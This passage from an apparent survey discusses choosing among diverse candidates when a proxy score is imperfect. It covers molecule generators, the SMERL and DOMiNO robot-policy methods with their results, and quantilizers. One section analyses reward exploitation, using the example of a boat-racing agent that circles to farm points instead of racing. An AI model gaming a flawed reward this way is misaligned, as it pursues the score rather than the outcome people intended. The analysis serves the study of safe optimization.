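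Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the models' predictions agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half. For JAK2, another protein, they used forests with more trees and required each final branch to cover at least three molecules. They also started the generators from molecules like those in the training data. With these changes, the gap between the models nearly disappeared.

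The molecules were still often useless as drugs. Many of those from one generator, a neural network that writes molecules as text, had repeated rings of a certain type or long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms. All the models gave such molecules high scores, so comparing the models could not reveal the fault. Pairing the molecules may have weakened the comparison further, since two models that learn from very similar molecules are likely to make the same mistakes. Ten varied molecules from that generator could all be useless as drugs. Drawing candidates from several generators might help if the others don't have the same fault.

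A laboratory assay could catch errors that the scoring models share, but Langevin and colleagues didn't make or test any of the molecules. An assay of activity alone would also miss some problems, because a molecule can bind to its target and still be unstable or very hard to make.

Generators may not supply varied candidates. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* warns that optimizing for a score can reduce chemical variety as well as exploit misleading patterns in the score. In 2026, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* still listed both problems among the persistent failures of molecule design. The two problems make each other worse, because if a generator produces only one kind of molecule, a scoring error about that kind affects every candidate.

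Language models that design molecules over several rounds can also waste attempts on such errors. In *SMDD-Bench* (2026), agents kept testing variants of structures that had already failed, without working out which feature was responsible. They also tended to generate new molecules instead of choosing among those that had passed earlier tests, so they could miss a good candidate they already had.

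### SMERL: trying several policies after something changes

Robot experiments can test directly whether a set contains something better than the favourite, because a simulator can run every candidate. Researchers usually train several policies in one environment, change the environment, and then test them all. The reward in the original environment serves as the proxy score, and the reward after the change as the true value.

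Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, give the example of someone who knows several paths through a forest. If a tree blocks the shortest path, they can take another that is only slightly longer. Their method, SMERL, trains one neural network to follow several policies, each with its own label. While it acts, a second network looks at the robot's current state and guesses which policy is in control. A policy receives

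task reward + α × bonus,

but the bonus applies only if the policy's total task reward is within a fixed margin ε of the best. The bonus is

log(probability that the second network gives to the correct policy) − log(1 / number of policies).

With five policies, the bonus is zero if the second network guesses blindly, giving the correct policy a probability of 0.2. If it gives the correct policy a probability of 0.9, the bonus is log 4.5, or about 1.5. The policies therefore learn to reach states that identify them, for instance by taking different routes to the same goal. A policy loses the bonus if it no longer does the task well enough to stay within the margin.

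Kumar and colleagues also state which changes an ideal set could handle. The policy that is best after the change must have scored within ε of the best before it, and it must behave the same way in both environments. The change may affect the reward as well as the environment. If the new reward stands for what people care about, the first condition means that the truly best policy is in the near-optimal set. Brill and colleagues hoped this would often be true of plans. Kumar and colleagues prove that every deterministic near-optimal policy is the best policy after some such change. Covering all these changes can therefore take very many policies, and a set of five will miss most of the changes.

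SMERL trained five policies for each of three simulated robots. The tests then added an obstacle, a push on a joint or a temporary motor failure. After each change, the robot tried every policy once and kept the one with the highest reward. SMERL did as well as or better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all nine combinations of robot and change, over three training runs each. Under the largest changes, every method failed on most tests.

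For one robot, Kumar and colleagues report how each policy did as the push on a joint grew stronger. All the totals are negative, so a number closer to zero is better:

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

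Policy 5 scored highest before the change. With a force of 300, switching to policy 1 roughly halved the loss. With 500, the best choice was policy 3, which had originally scored lowest. So the set contained better policies than policy 5, but they couldn't be identified from their original scores. With 900, all five policies did badly, and switching gained only about 44 points.

The improvement depended on how the policy was chosen. At all six forces that Kumar and colleagues tested, a policy picked at random would have done worse on average than policy 5. With a force of 300, the random pick would have averaged −528. The robot avoided this because it could try each policy and observe its actual reward. A person choosing among five essays or investment plans can rarely test them this way, and some plans do harm the first time anyone tries them.

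Some of the improvement also came from having several attempts. Five policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no bonus for differing from one another, beat a single policy in eight of the nine combinations. SMERL's advantage over those five policies is therefore better evidence that variety helped than its advantage over a single policy.

### DOMiNO: a floor on reward and a push apart

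Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, set the problem up as constrained optimization. Their method looks for the most varied set of policies such that each one satisfies

average reward ≥ α × best average reward,

where α is usually 0.9. One policy pursues only the task reward, and its average supplies the best value. The others receive a mixture of task reward and a bonus for difference. The program automatically gives more weight to the task when a policy falls below the limit, and less when it is above.

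To measure difference, the program averages the positions and velocities of the robot's joints over time for each policy. It compares each policy with the one whose averages are closest to its own. Suppose a walking robot's left foot averages 0.3 metres off the ground with one policy and 0.1 metres with its nearest neighbour. The bonus for that feature is (0.3 − 0.1) × the foot's current height, so the policy gets a larger bonus by lifting the foot higher. In another version, the bonus shrinks to zero as the distance between the two policies' averages approaches a target, and turns negative beyond it.

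On a task that rewards a simulated walker for standing, ten policies learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with the legs spread, or while stamping. A lower α allowed more variety. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the choice of features matters a great deal. Raw joint positions would not help in comparing two pieces of writing.

*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that the multiplicative limit also requires a positive reward. If the best total is −72, as in the table above, 90 percent of it is −65, which no policy reaches. SMERL's fixed margin avoids this problem.

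Zahavy and colleagues tested ten policies on walking and standing tasks after changes to the robot or its surroundings, including one in which two joints periodically stopped responding. They ran each policy ten times, chose the best, and measured it over 40 more runs, repeating the whole procedure for 20 training seeds. The chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only for reward when the changes were small, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large.

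That factor compares ten policies with one, so it includes any gain that comes from having more attempts rather than from training the policies to differ. The experiment also had a fairer control, ten policies trained only for reward, but the headline figure doesn't use it. Zahavy and colleagues say they aimed to validate the method, not to prove it better than others. They did find SMERL harder to tune, because the bonus weight that worked best for ten policies produced no variety at other set sizes.

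### When every high scorer exploits the reward

Both robot experiments tested errors other than a wrong reward. The reward function remained correct, since going forward or standing up was still what the researchers wanted. A broken motor ruins a gait that relies on it but may not affect one that doesn't. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong reward limits their method too, because the method only learns several ways to earn that reward.

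If the reward is wrong, requiring near-optimality can force every candidate to exploit the error. In one boat-racing game, circling to hit targets scored more than racing. Suppose circling earns 100 points and the best honest race earns 70. With α = 0.9, each policy must average at least 90 points, so even a policy that mixes the two must circle in at least two-thirds of its games. The bonus for difference then produces ten policies that circle in different ways. Lowering α to 0.7 allows honest racing, but it also allows any other policy that scores at least 70, and the bonus doesn't favour racing over driving backwards.

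A quantilizer handles this example well if the base distribution does. If careful players circle in one game out of 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer that draws whole games circles in at most 1 percent of them, and nearly all its other games are good races. But it offers no special protection against a broken motor. If all gaits scored about the same before the motor failed, and only one in 20 still works, a single draw finds a working gait 5 percent of the time.

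No study discussed here compared a varied set with quantilization. A fair comparison would use the same generator and number of scored samples for both methods, and would test both methods' candidates in the changed environment. In the gait example, ten independent draws from the quantilizer would include a working gait 40 percent of the time. Ten gaits trained to differ would do better if the working gait is unlike the common ones, but could do worse if it is a slight variation on one of them.

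The comparison would also have to count the harm done during the trials. The expected hidden harm from running ten draws from a 0.1-quantilizer can be up to 100 times that from one draw from the base distribution, however well the selector chooses afterwards. No such limit is known for policies trained to differ from one another. Harm during trials hardly matters in a simulator, but it could decide the comparison for a robot that works around people.
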